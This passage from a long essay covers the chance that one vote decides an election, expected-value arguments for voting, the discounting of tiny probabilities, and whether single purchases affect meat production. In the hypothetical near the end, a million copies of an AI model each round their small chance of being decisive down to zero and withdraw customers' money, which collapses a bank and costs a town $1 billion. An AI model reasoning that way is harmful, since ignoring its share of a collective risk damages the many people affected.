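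More recent counts are larger, but they don't give a probability because they lack the total number of elections held. Lucas (2026) reports figures from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia showing that 660 US elections from 2018 to 2025 had a margin of fewer than ten votes, including 94 with a margin of one. Lucas also cites a database from the Public Interest Legal Foundation, an election integrity group, with 1,371 ties and 530 one-vote wins since 1992.

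The second database also looks incomplete, because it has more than twice as many ties as one-vote wins. One-vote wins should be about twice as common as ties, since either side can win by one when the number of votes is odd, but an even number can tie in only one way. Perhaps ties are easier to find because officials have to break them and newspapers tend to report how.

The records can also test the square-root law, under which a state with a hundred times as many voters as another should have a typical percentage margin a tenth as large. In their study of voting power, Gelman and colleagues fitted the curve

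margin = c × n^α

to the presidential results in every state from 1960 to 2000. Here c is a constant, n is the number of voters, and α (the Greek letter alpha) measures how quickly margins shrink as electorates grow. The square-root law requires an α of −0.5. If size made no difference, α would be 0. The best fit was −0.16, which means that a hundred times as many voters reduces the typical margin only by about half.

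They then repeated the test on state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe, leaving out races in which the loser received less than 10% of the vote. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Together, the results are roughly consistent with an α of −0.1, so p is proportional to 1/n^0.9. Making the electorate 100 times as large would reduce a voter's chance of being decisive by a factor of about 63, compared with 10 under the square-root law and 100 under the 1/n law. The 1/n law therefore slightly understates a voter's chance in large elections, but it is much more accurate than the square-root law.

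### Recounts and lawsuits

In 2000 George W. Bush won the presidency by 537 votes in Florida, after the US Supreme Court stopped a recount. Such disputes hardly change p, the chance of being decisive. Gelman and Katz showed this for a case in which each extra vote raises Alice's chance of winning by about the same small amount.

Gelman and colleagues prove in an appendix that the steps can also be uneven. Let π(k) be the probability that Alice is eventually declared the winner if k people voted for her. (Here π is just the name of a function, not the number 3.14.) It is 0 when she has clearly lost and 1 when she has clearly won. In between, it depends on recounts, courts and luck. One more vote for Alice raises her chance by

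π(k + 1) − π(k).

Suppose π, Alice's chance of winning, is 0 at 498 votes, 0.1 at 499, 0.3 at 500, 0.9 at 501 and 1 at 502. The four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. However many steps there are, they add up to 1, because π rises from 0 to 1 over the disputed range. If every total in that range is about equally likely, with probability f(½)/n, then the expected effect of a vote is f(½)/n times the sum of the steps, or f(½)/n, the same as if the count were perfect.

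The proof does not require fair judges. If the courts gave every disputed election to Bob, π would stay at 0 throughout the disputed range and jump to 1 at the end. The decisive vote would be the one that put Alice's lead beyond dispute. The proof also does not require an exact margin at which the lawyers step in, a cutoff that one of Gelman's readers found hard to believe in. As UnHerd points out, a legal challenge is less likely to succeed against a lead of 100 votes than against a lead of one, and less likely still against a lead of 1,000.

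The disputed range still has to be narrow. In Gelman and colleagues' example, disputes arise within half a percentage point of a tie, while forecasters can predict the result only to within about 2 points.

Another reader of the 2016 map worried that cheats might alter thousands of votes whenever a race is close, which would push the final tally away from a tie and could make a one-vote margin a thousand times rarer. Gelman replied that a 1 in 1,000 chance of such interference lowers p by only about a thousandth. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks cheating is routine, but the proof about recounts suggests a better reply. If Bob's supporters can always add 5,000 false votes, Alice needs an honest lead of more than 5,000, and one honest vote can still decide whether she has it.

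### Estimating the chance for a new AI system

The forecasters had a long record of past elections, polls of the current one, and a threshold fixed by law. A company releasing a new AI model has nothing comparable. In the bank example, it would need to know how many of the million copies are likely to withdraw their customers' money, how uncertain that number is, and how many withdrawals the bank can survive.

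Not knowing the exact threshold may be the smallest of these problems. An uncertain threshold works much like a disputed election, because each withdrawal within a range of totals slightly raises the chance of failure. Tests before release could serve as a poll, although copies may behave differently once real money is involved.

The lack of a past record is a more serious problem. The 1998 model's estimate of national swings was based on eleven presidential elections. For a new AI model, the equivalent is an estimate of how far all the copies might shift together because of something in their shared weights or in the day's news, and there may be no earlier release similar enough to base it on. The size of these shared shifts largely determines how likely the total is to land near the threshold.

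Morris and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2020 when they tried to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning California. They forecast that he would get 33% of the vote there. They thought they could estimate his chance of reaching 35% reasonably well, but that any model of the step from 35% to 50% would be "completely speculative", because they could think of no precursor events for it. A developer could still choose a curve and calculate p from it, but the answer might depend almost entirely on which curve it chose, as with the District of Columbia. To do better, it would need records of near misses, such as days on which 50,000 or 100,000 copies withdrew money from the same bank at once.

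## The argument that the stakes grow as the chance shrinks

An American voter in a competitive state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding who becomes president. If she votes only for her own benefit, that chance is far too small to justify a trip to the polling station. The economist Anthony Downs described the puzzle in 1957, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. Voting takes time and trouble, and one vote almost never changes anything for the person who casts it, yet people vote in their millions. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook developed the reasoning into a "calculus of voting". Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, write it as

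ΔU = pB − c.

Here ΔU is what the voter gains by voting instead of staying at home, and B is what her candidate's victory is worth to her. Her chance of deciding the election, p, is half the chance of a tie, and c is the cost of voting minus any satisfaction she gets from the act itself.

Suppose that a million people vote and each candidate is equally likely to get any share from 47% to 53%. The chance p that one vote decides the election is then about 1 in 120,000. Even if her candidate's victory were worth $10,000 to a voter personally, her vote would be worth about 8 cents to her, less than the bus fare to the polling place.

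People may vote because they enjoy it or feel a duty to do it, which would make c, the net cost of voting, negative. But this doesn't explain why turnout is higher in close elections, since a duty to vote should be just as strong in a landslide year. Edlin and colleagues argue that the theory becomes a tautology if one adds that the duty feels stronger when the race is close.

### Counting everyone's benefit

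The philosopher Derek Parfit kept the formula but changed whose benefit it counts. In a letter to a philosophy journal, Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, answered two essays which held that people who try to do the most good should ignore very tiny chances, and so have no reason to vote. The reply reappears in Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, with two candidates called Superior and Inferior. Parfit took from Riker and Ordeshook an estimate that a vote in a large, marginal state had a 1 in 100 million chance of making a difference. There were 200 million Americans at the time, so the expected benefit of a vote for Superior was

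average benefit per American × 200 million ÷ 100 million,

or twice the average benefit. If voting costs $10 in time and trouble, it is worthwhile as long as Superior's victory would be worth more than $5 to the average American. This is a net average. Some people would be better off under Inferior, and their losses count against the total. Parfit thought that he would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that the difference between two presidents is that large.

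The numbers in this example are convenient, but the cancellation is general. If an election affects N people and the better result is worth b to each of them on average, the stakes are Nb. If the chance of deciding it is k/N for some constant k, the expected benefit is

(k/N) × Nb = kb,

whatever the size of N. Edlin and colleagues give an example in which one candidate is $10 better for each citizen, a third of the population votes, and the result could again be anywhere from 47% to 53%.

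| Population | Voters | Chance of deciding | Total stakes | Expected benefit of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 120 | $30,000 | $250 |
| 3 million | 1 million | 1 in 120,000 | $30 million | $250 |
| 300 million | 100 million | 1 in 12 million | $3 billion | $250 |

The argument also holds for a voter who is partly selfish. The model allows for this by multiplying benefits to other people by a factor α. With an α of 0.1, she cares a tenth as much about a stranger's dollar as about her own, so the $250 is worth $25 to her. That is still about 300 times the 8 cents she could expect from a private prize of $10,000 in the million-voter election. A mostly selfish person who votes therefore has reason to choose the candidate she thinks is better for the country.

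Surveys give this some support. In the 2001 British Election Study, 66% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups that people care about, such as pensioners, but only 25% said the same of benefits for themselves and their families. People may give survey answers that flatter them, and the researchers present this evidence as suggestive, not as a rigorous test.

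The argument depends on the stakes growing with the electorate. When a club votes on which of two people gets the last parking space, doubling the membership lowers each member's chance of being decisive but doesn't raise the stakes. The chance must also shrink no faster than about 1/N, where N is the number of voters. In Brennan's model of independent voters it shrinks exponentially, and no plausible growth in the stakes can offset this.

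### Why turnout doesn't collapse

If few people vote, each vote is more likely to decide the result. Edlin and colleagues use this feedback to explain why turnout settles at a sizeable share of the electorate. They take p, the chance that one vote is decisive, to be 10/n in a close election with n voters, and assume that a third of the population, N, is eligible. If a share T of those eligible votes, n is NT/3, and the expected benefit of a vote is 30/T times the benefit per person.

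Suppose that the better result is worth 25 cents per person affected, after each voter discounts it for selfishness, and that the cost of voting is spread evenly from nothing to $30 among eligible voters. At a turnout of 50%, a vote is worth 25 cents × 60, or $15. Half of eligible voters have costs below $15, so half vote, and turnout stays at 50%.

If the election mattered only a quarter as much and turnout stayed at 50%, a vote would be worth $3.75, and only 12.5% of people would find it worthwhile to vote. But if so few voted, a vote would be worth $15 again, and many of the others would want to return. The figures are consistent at a turnout of 25%, where a vote is worth $7.50 and a quarter of people have costs below that. Turnout therefore falls by half, whereas without the feedback it would have fallen by three quarters.

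In a version of the model with a more elaborate spread of costs, turnout stayed between 20% and 80% while the importance of the election varied a hundredfold. Part of this stability comes from people who would vote whatever was at stake because they enjoy it or think it is their duty. They make up between 6.7% and 31% of the eligible population, depending on the version of the model. Purely selfish voters would produce the same feedback, but their turnout in a large election would settle below 1%.

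### Barnett's two conditions

Barnett turns the argument into a test that a voter can apply without a forecasting model. Let d be the chance that her vote makes or breaks a tie. Making or breaking a tie is worth half an election, so the expected benefit is

½ × b × N × d.

The expected benefit of voting is greater than its cost, c, if two conditions hold. The stakes condition is that the average benefit per citizen, b, is more than 2c. The chances condition is that d is at least 1/N. If d is exactly 1/N, the expected benefit is b/2, which is greater than c under the stakes condition.

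Brennan's example of a candidate worth $33 billion gives a very different result under this test. Her victory is worth about $270 for each of the 122 million voters. If d is 1/N, the expected benefit of a vote for her is half of that, or $134.92. Someone who gives up $20 worth of time to vote for her therefore provides almost seven times as much in expected benefit to the public.

To illustrate the stakes condition, Barnett points out that the US government collects about $10,000 a year in taxes per citizen. If one candidate would spend this money 5% more efficiently than the other, the difference is $500 per citizen each year. The condition fails if the candidates have similar policies, or if one would help the countryside about as much as the other would help the cities.

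The chances condition fails more often. In *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman (2020) objects that a tie in a voter's own state may not decide the presidency and that the underdog has almost no chance in many states. He concludes that, at most, the argument gave people in seven states a reason to vote in 2020.

Freiman is right about the two-stage system, but a chance below 1/N does not by itself make voting pointless, because large stakes can make up for it. Gelman's 2020 model gave a Californian a 1 in 9.4 billion chance of being decisive. With 330 million Americans and the factor of one half, her vote was worth about 0.018 times the average American's benefit from the better president. If voting cost her $10, that benefit had to be roughly $570 for her vote to be worthwhile, which is about a year of Barnett's 5% gain in efficiency.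 In Pennsylvania, which is not on Freiman's list, the chance was 1 in 7.7 million, so 47 cents was enough.

### Elections with two likely results

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, accept the stakes condition and attack Barnett's argument for the other condition. That argument assumes that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half the votes as to get any particular smaller share. Barnett mentions an exception, in which one of two polls is a fraud, and Liron and Enoch reply that exceptions may be common.

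In their examples, Daisy is polling at 52%. Pollsters may have trouble reaching some of Donald's supporters, in which case she will get about 52% if the polls have been corrected for this and about 48% if not. Or a terrorist attack just before the election might turn 4% of voters against her because she is the more dovish candidate, or 4% of voters might follow a guru who may change his mind. In each case, the probability distribution of her vote share has two peaks, one near 52% and one near 48%, and a tie lies in the dip between them. They cite research on the 2016 US election, in which some polls included too few white voters without college degrees and there was a late swing to Donald Trump. They do not estimate how often such two-peaked distributions occur.

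One of Barnett's replies, in correspondence that Liron and Enoch report, is that the problem disappears when the possible error is about as large as the favourite's lead. If Daisy polls at 54% and the guru can move 4 points, the second hill is right at 50%, and a tie becomes more likely. Liron and Enoch answer with a case in which this cannot happen. Donald belongs to a minority that seldom votes and turns out in large numbers only if the polls are close. When it does, the surge always carries him well past 50%.

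Barnett also suggested that voters rarely know where the hills are. Liron and Enoch tentatively respond that uncertainty about the shape of a probability distribution may differ in kind from uncertainty about the votes. But to calculate an expected benefit, a voter has to average over the possible shapes, and averaging largely flattens hills whose locations are unknown. Liron and Enoch also make the stronger point that a voter may know a good deal about the hills in her own election.

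A short calculation, which neither side makes, shows that even known hills need not make a tie very unlikely. Suppose that Daisy has an even chance of being in the 52% case or the 48% case, and that the forecast has a standard error of 1 point in each. Her share is then almost four times as likely to be 48% as 50%, so Barnett's assumption fails. But the density at 50% is still 5.4, so by the 1/n law the chance of a tie is 5.4/n, more than five times what the chances condition requires. The chance would fall below 1/n only if the standard error within each case were under about 0.7 points, and getting within 2 points is a good result for election forecasters.

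Barnett's proof therefore fails in such cases, but its conclusion usually still holds. The objection becomes serious when the hills are far apart, which is true of few human electorates. With hills at 40% and 60% and a standard error of 2 points, the chance of a tie is less than a ten-thousandth of 1/n.

### Voting for the wrong candidate

In *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting*, Brennan (2020) accepts much of the criticism and agrees that the chances in his book were far too low. He argues that if a vote in New Mexico can do $50,000 of expected good, a figure he takes from the work of Edlin and colleagues, then a vote for the wrong candidate there can do $50,000 of expected harm. This makes it harder for him to argue that nobody has a duty to vote, but easier to argue that people who vote badly should stay at home.

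How much this matters depends on how reliable the voter is. Let r be the probability that she has picked the better candidate, and suppose for simplicity that a wrong choice costs as much as a right one gains. The expected benefit of her vote is then multiplied by

r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1.

In Barnett's example, a vote has an expected value of $134.92 if the voter's judgment is 100% reliable. That value falls to about $27 at 60% reliability, about $13 at 55%, and zero at 50%. Below 50%, the vote does expected harm.

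Brennan believes that most voters are near 50%. Brennan's *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), a blog post for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time), argues that voters usually support a party for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Brennan also complains that enthusiasts ignore how votes cancel each other. This complaint is weaker, because p already accounts for the other side's votes. Two neighbours with opposite views can agree to stay at home without changing the result, but if one votes anyway, the other's absence can change it.

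The philosopher Richard Chappell (2020), in *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis*, replies that ignorance of the exact stakes does not reduce a voter's confidence about which candidate is better to 50%. A candidate who seems better may turn out worse than expected, but may equally turn out better, and if the voter has no reason to think one surprise likelier than the other, these possibilities cancel out. She can then rely on the evidence she has, for instance that one candidate openly undermines democratic institutions.

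A commenter called Doug objected that the unknowns might not be symmetrical, because American politics tends to swing back and a good president may provoke a backlash that does more harm than the presidency did good. Chappell found this more troubling than Brennan's argument but doubted that backlashes are usually equal and opposite, since reforms such as broad social services tend to last. Doug also described a cook who could either vote or work an extra hour and give the wages to an effective charity. Chappell conceded that voting is not always the best use of the time. Barnett's test compares voting only with staying at home.

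Barnett's conclusion is about a well-informed voter, so it is compatible with much of what Brennan says about real voters. But voters have to judge their own reliability, which is hard because a partisan who is right 50% of the time may feel sure of being right.

### Whether very small chances count at all

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that a chance of 1 in 10 million should affect a decision, however much is at stake. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. One reason is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each tail. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value would pay any price to play, and would almost certainly end up poor. In 1714, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus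 Bernoulli suggested ignoring the tiny chances, which philosophers now call Nicolausian discounting.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason why rounding to zero can be sensible, which is that evidence about very improbable outcomes is often too coarse to support a definite number. This applies well to estimates like the one for the District of Columbia, which depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, so little is lost by ignoring it. It applies less well to competitive states, where the estimates agree fairly well. In the comments on *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman rejects the idea that all chances below 1 in 10,000 are alike, because a chance of 1 in a million and one of 1 in a billion can call for different decisions.

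A fixed cutoff also gives strange results in ordinary cases. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, starting from −1. With ten million equally likely payments, the average is about $5 million and the most a player can lose is a dollar. Anyone should play, but each payment has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, so a person who ignores every chance below 1 in a million would ignore all of them. Pruss takes this as a reason to amend the rule, not to abandon it. An election raises the same problem. If a million voters could divide in any way, every exact total is about as improbable as a tie, even though one of them has to happen.

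Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that setting the probability of something to zero distorts every decision where that possibility is relevant. For example, a voter who treats a tie as impossible should refuse to spend a penny on a ticket that pays a billion dollars if the vote is tied.

Parfit argues that it may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer cannot ignore the same chance of killing a million. He also points out that small risks add up when they are repeated. Suppose a hundred reactors each have a thousand critical parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. Over ten days, that makes a million such chances. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, even though no engineer ever ignored a chance above one in a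 million.

A defender of discounting could reply that the engineers should judge the whole series together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that people wear seatbelts to reduce their overall risk, so the practice doesn't show that a single one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff justifies a sacrifice. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, uses series of choices to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Over a long series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time, and Zhao argues that this preference should guide each choice in the series. On either view, an agent may be wrong to consider only its own small chance.

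### A million agents who round down

In the bank example, the agents taking the risk are a million copies of one AI model. Suppose each copy has no idea how many of the others will withdraw, so its chance of being decisive is 1 in a million. The town would lose $1 billion if the bank failed, so the expected loss from one withdrawal is $1,000. A copy that compares this with the $50 its customer would gain leaves the money in the bank. If all the copies do the same, the bank survives and the customers miss out on a total of $50 million.

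If each copy treats one in a million as zero, it ignores the expected loss, counts only the $50, and withdraws. All the others do the same, so the bank fails and the town loses $1 billion in exchange for $50 million. Each copy ignored only $1,000, but across a million copies that adds up to $1 billion, which in this example is exactly the town's loss.

The same rule would have caused no trouble if the developer had applied it to all the copies together. Given each copy's initial beliefs, the chance that at least 500,000 would withdraw was about one half, which is too large to round down to zero. The error comes from dividing a large risk into a million parts and then ignoring each part because it is small.

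A copy that knows the others will round down can expect all 999,999 of them to withdraw, so its chance of being decisive is zero even without rounding. Parfit treated cases like this separately. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither makes a difference, yet both act wrongly. In 1984 he explained this by saying that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew that explanation and held that we never need to appeal to what sets of acts do. This change does not affect his argument about small chances, but that argument applies only while an agent still has some chance of being decisive.

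## Thresholds outside elections: when the average effect misleads

Unlike elections, many collective harms have no threshold fixed by law and no public count. A shopper buying a chicken doesn't know how many other people will buy one this month, or how many sales it takes before a farm raises more birds. Several consequentialists, philosophers who judge acts by their consequences, have still applied the voter's reasoning to such purchases. Their difficulty is that one sale seems far too small to affect the poultry industry.

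Peter Singer argued in 1980 that a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens from factory farms is worth as much as the certainty of saving ten. Alastair Norcross made a similar argument in 2004. Suppose the average person eats 25 chickens a year, and the industry cuts production only when 10,000 people stop eating chicken, and then by 250,000 birds a year. One person who stops has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the cut. The expected effect is 25 birds a year, the same number that person would have eaten. Both philosophers admitted they didn't know the real figures.

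Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that the real figures don't matter. Suppose that every T sales lead a butcher to order another T chickens. Whatever T is, one purchase has a 1 in T chance of triggering the order, so its expected effect is

(1/T) × T = 1 chicken.

This is also the average effect, since T purchases lead to T more birds. Kagan concludes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, a shopper can know that the purchase does more expected harm than good without knowing anything about T.

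### When the expected effect equals the average

If T is 50, a purchase triggers an order only when other people have bought exactly 49 chickens since the last order. Kagan's figure of 1 in 50 depends on the assumption that this number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49. Similarly, if buses run every ten minutes, someone who arrives at a random time has a one in ten chance of waiting less than a minute, but the chance is different for someone who plans their arrival using the timetable.

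A similar assumption gives the same result for any pattern of thresholds. Let H(k) be the total harm when k people act. If k others act, one more act adds H(k + 1) − H(k). With three people, the number of others who act can be 0, 1 or 2. If these are equally likely, the expected effect of one act is

[H(1) − H(0) + H(2) − H(1) + H(3) − H(2)] / 3 = [H(3) − H(0)] / 3.

The middle terms cancel, so the average is the harm done by all three people divided by three. For n people, the average is [H(n) − H(0)]/n, whether the harm occurs gradually or all at once.

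### Budolfson's T-shirts

An agent who knows more may get a very different answer. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next.

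For a purchase to cause one extra T-shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run. Given Richard's sales record, the chance is much smaller. If monthly sales follow a normal curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the threshold is six standard deviations away, and the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a T-shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of a purchase is then about 0.00000006 of a T-shirt.

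Budolfson thinks meat is much the same. Some of it goes out of date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and ends up as pet food. This slack acts as a buffer at each stage between the shopper and the farm, and even small buffers are enough if they are reliable. Budolfson compares the shopper to a voter who knows that one candidate has a solid lead.

Even a purchase that did affect prices might not affect the number of animals. Many American ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and accept whatever price they get. If conditions worsen, they may feed the herd less. Ranchers who lease government land tend to graze the maximum their permits allow. A price change of one cent would therefore have very little effect on the number of cattle.

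Budolfson also argues that turning off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power generators produce. This example is less convincing. A power grid stores very little energy, so over time generators have to produce about as much as people use, even if nobody can measure one household's share.

### What a buffer tells the shopper

The T-shirt example shows that Kagan's conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of thresholds alone. Budolfson's critics accept this but deny that shoppers are in the position of Richard's customers. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman 2018) distinguishes two kinds of buffer. The first is stock, as when an egg producer restocks a warehouse only when it is nearly empty. The thresholds are then further apart, but each one triggers a larger delivery, so the expected effect can stay the same. The second is constant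 waste that one more sale doesn't change, such as chickens that go missing because it would cost too much to track them all.

*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) illustrates constant waste with two imaginary shops. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month, while ProdigalCo orders a thousand more and disposes of the leftovers. Both shops adjust their orders to sales in the same way, so an extra purchase has the same effect at ProdigalCo as at Frugalmart, despite ProdigalCo's surplus.

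So we can know that buffers exist without knowing how far away the next threshold is. McMullen and Halteman add that the thresholds move, because a farm's decisions depend on feed costs and other expenses as well as on prices. Most farms absorb a small fall in price, as Budolfson says, but a few are barely profitable, and a slightly lower price may cause one of them to lose a contract or sell its land. These effects take six months to a year, so a study of what ranchers do this season could miss them.

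Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, also doubts that even industry experts could locate the long-run thresholds. He recognises an exception when somebody has arranged a system so that demand stays well away from the threshold. A person can then be confident of being far from the threshold without knowing where it is or how high demand is. Richard's business may be like this, but Hedden sees little reason to expect it of a world market with many independent producers. Engineers and regulators, however, do build in such margins, for example when they design a bridge to carry far more than its normal traffic or require a bank to hold more cash than its customers usually withdraw.

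### Evidence from the chicken market

Isaacs and colleagues also use market data, citing an estimate that a million extra chicken purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens. The increase is smaller than a million because higher demand raises the price, which puts off some other buyers. This answers part of Budolfson's argument that a shopper's signal gets lost on its way through a long supply chain.

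Suppose that only 10% of shops' orders reach the wholesaler, and only 10% of the orders it passes on reach the farm. Only one order in a hundred then gets through, so the expected effect of a single purchase is a hundredth of what it would be if every order arrived, and so is the expected effect of a million purchases. Since a million purchases do have a large effect in the real market, the real supply chain cannot be losing nearly all the signals from purchases.

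Isaacs and colleagues argue that the first of the million purchases has about the same expected effect as the average one, because shoppers don't know exactly how many chickens Americans will eat. Suppose a well-informed shopper expects the total this year to be 9.6 billion, with a standard deviation of 10 million. A million more purchases would shift that estimate by only a tenth of a standard deviation. As far as the shopper can tell, the first purchase is therefore about as likely to hit a threshold as the millionth, so its expected effect must be close to the average of 0.76 chickens. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that it is at least 0.68, provided that a million extra purchases never lead to more than two million extra birds.

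The moral argument would still hold if the expected effect were much smaller. A broiler chicken spends about 40 days on a factory farm. If the expected effect were 0.25 chickens, the expected suffering would be about the same as one chicken spending 10 days there, which Isaacs and colleagues think is still far more suffering than a meal is worth.

A long sales record can lower the expected effect, but perhaps by less than people might expect. The philosopher Andrew Chignell imagines a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens a month to make just under 20 million sandwiches. It orders 5,000 fewer if monthly sales fall below 19.9 million, but sales have stayed between 19.9 and 20 million for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches still leads to more than 0.08 extra chickens in expectation. Ten years is only 120 months, so even a perfect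 record leaves perhaps a 1% chance that next month's sales will fall outside that range. For the expected effect to be below 0.001 chickens, a customer would have to be more than 99% sure that sales will use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens.

Past sales are also a poor guide when habits are changing. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, Chappell points out that we can be confident in buffers only if consumption is stable or predictable. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons has reason to suspect that others are too, and should be less sure that the next threshold is far away.

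Not everyone accepts these replies. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, a paper in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, calls attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. Schwarz (2025), in *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism*, suggests that the replies may better support the view that being vegan is good than the view that it is a duty. For chickens, the market data favour Kagan's conclusion, although his original argument was too simple. Another product with a known threshold and steady sales could still be like Richard's T-shirts.

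### Whether individuals and groups get the same answer

Chappell has another reply, which applies even if the buffers are reliable. Suppose B people would have to change their habits to get past the buffers, and C people would be willing to change if morality required it. If B is larger than C, the willing people cannot achieve anything even together, so it is no objection to consequentialism that it doesn't require any one of them to try. If C is at least as large as B, the willing people could get past the buffers, so none of them should be especially confident that the buffers will hold. Either way, Chappell argues, the verdict for each person agrees with the verdict for the group.

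The weak point is the case where C is large enough. Willing people may be able to cross a threshold together while each has good evidence that the others won't try. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, give an example with two people. Jack and Jill can each have a meat dinner or a vegan one, and a single animal dies if either or both choose meat. Suppose that a meat dinner is worth 5, a vegan dinner is worth 3, and the animal's death counts as −10. The total value is then:

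| | Jill chooses meat | Jill chooses vegan |
|---|---|---|
| Jack chooses meat | 0 | −2 |
| Jack chooses vegan | −2 | 6 |

The best result is a total of 6, which they get if both choose vegan. But if Jill is certain that Jack will choose meat, she can't save the animal, and choosing meat herself raises the total from −2 to 0. Jack can reason the same way about Jill. If both do, they end up with a total of 0, even though each made the best choice given what the other did.

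Uncertainty can make the two verdicts agree again. Let q be the probability that Jack chooses vegan. If Jill chooses vegan, the expected total is 6q − 2(1 − q) = 8q − 2. If she chooses meat, it is −2q. Choosing vegan is therefore better whenever q is more than 0.2. Chappell's reply works for people who think that others might well cooperate, but not for agents who can predict that others won't, such as AI copies that know they are far past a threshold.

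### Hedden's two counterexamples

Hedden defends the appeal to expected value in most real cases, but gives two examples in which it fails for reasons unrelated to buffers.

In the first case, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven for eternity, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. There is a threshold, but nobody can be decisive, because adding one flip to a finite number leaves it finite and taking one away from an infinite number leaves it infinite. Each person's expected effect is therefore zero, although together they can send everyone to hell. Hedden accepts this result, noting that infinities are strange and that people have no firm conviction about what one person should do here.

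The other example comes from Parfit's harmless torturers. Many people each have a switch that slightly increases the voltage in a torture machine. The victim can't feel the difference any one switch makes, but all of them together cause agony. Hedden argues that at least one switch must make a difference to the pain, even if the victim can't tell which, because if every step left the pain exactly the same, the last state would be exactly as painful as the first.

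But a step can also lead to a result that is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Philosophers call two such results "on a par". Someone might consider a job in philosophy and a job in journalism on a par, and still consider them on a par if the philosophy job paid $100 more. If the two original jobs had been exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made the philosophy job better.

Hedden changes the torture machine so that each switch makes the pain a little more intense but also changes its type, from throbbing to burning or back. He supposes that burning pain is on a par with throbbing pain that is one level more or less intense. So no single switch makes the victim worse off, yet flipping all of them takes the victim from almost no pain to agony. There is no threshold at which the outcome becomes worse, so nobody can have a chance of being decisive in that sense.

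Whether a person may flip a switch then depends on how one should choose between options whose uncertain results are on a par. Under a rule proposed by Miriam Schoenfield, a person may flip the switch if they are certain that doing so won't make things worse. Under a rival rule, which Caspar Hare calls prospectism, an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one consistent ranking of the results that are on a par.

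Suppose that 100 people each have a switch, and one of them has no idea how many of the other 99 will flip theirs. If she flips hers, the total number of flips is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. If she doesn't, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The totals from 1 to 99 are equally likely either way, so they cancel out. The only difference is that flipping carries a 1 in 100 chance of the worst result, a total of 100, while not flipping carries the same chance of the best result, a total of 0. Since the best result ranks above the worst however the other totals are ranked, prospectism forbids flipping.

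This is the same cancellation that makes the expected effect equal to the average, and it depends on the same assumption about what others will do. If she knew exactly how many others would flip, it would be permissible under prospectism for her to flip too. Hedden therefore limits the argument to people who are very uncertain about what others will do, and makes it conditional on prospectism being right.

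### When others would step in

A person can also know that an act will trigger a threshold and still have no expected effect. Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, an equally capable scientist will take the job. The research needs only one person, so George would meet the threshold by accepting, but the research will happen whatever he decides.

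Like each of Arbital's two systems, George has a substitute who reacts to what he does, so a calculation that holds everyone else's behaviour fixed would give the wrong answer. Venkatesh thinks such substitution is common in markets. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, for example, companies need permits to emit carbon. If one customer buys less, the supplier may need fewer permits, and another company can buy the unused ones and emit the same amount. Cutting one's emissions by a tonne may therefore reduce total emissions by less than a tonne.

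### Choosing where to help

Most of this debate compares helping with doing nothing. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, compare different ways of helping. They argue that, other things being equal, a person's reason to contribute to a cause should be proportional to the contribution's expected benefit. On their view, a volunteer should prefer a close local race to a governor's race that is already safe, even though the governor's office matters more.

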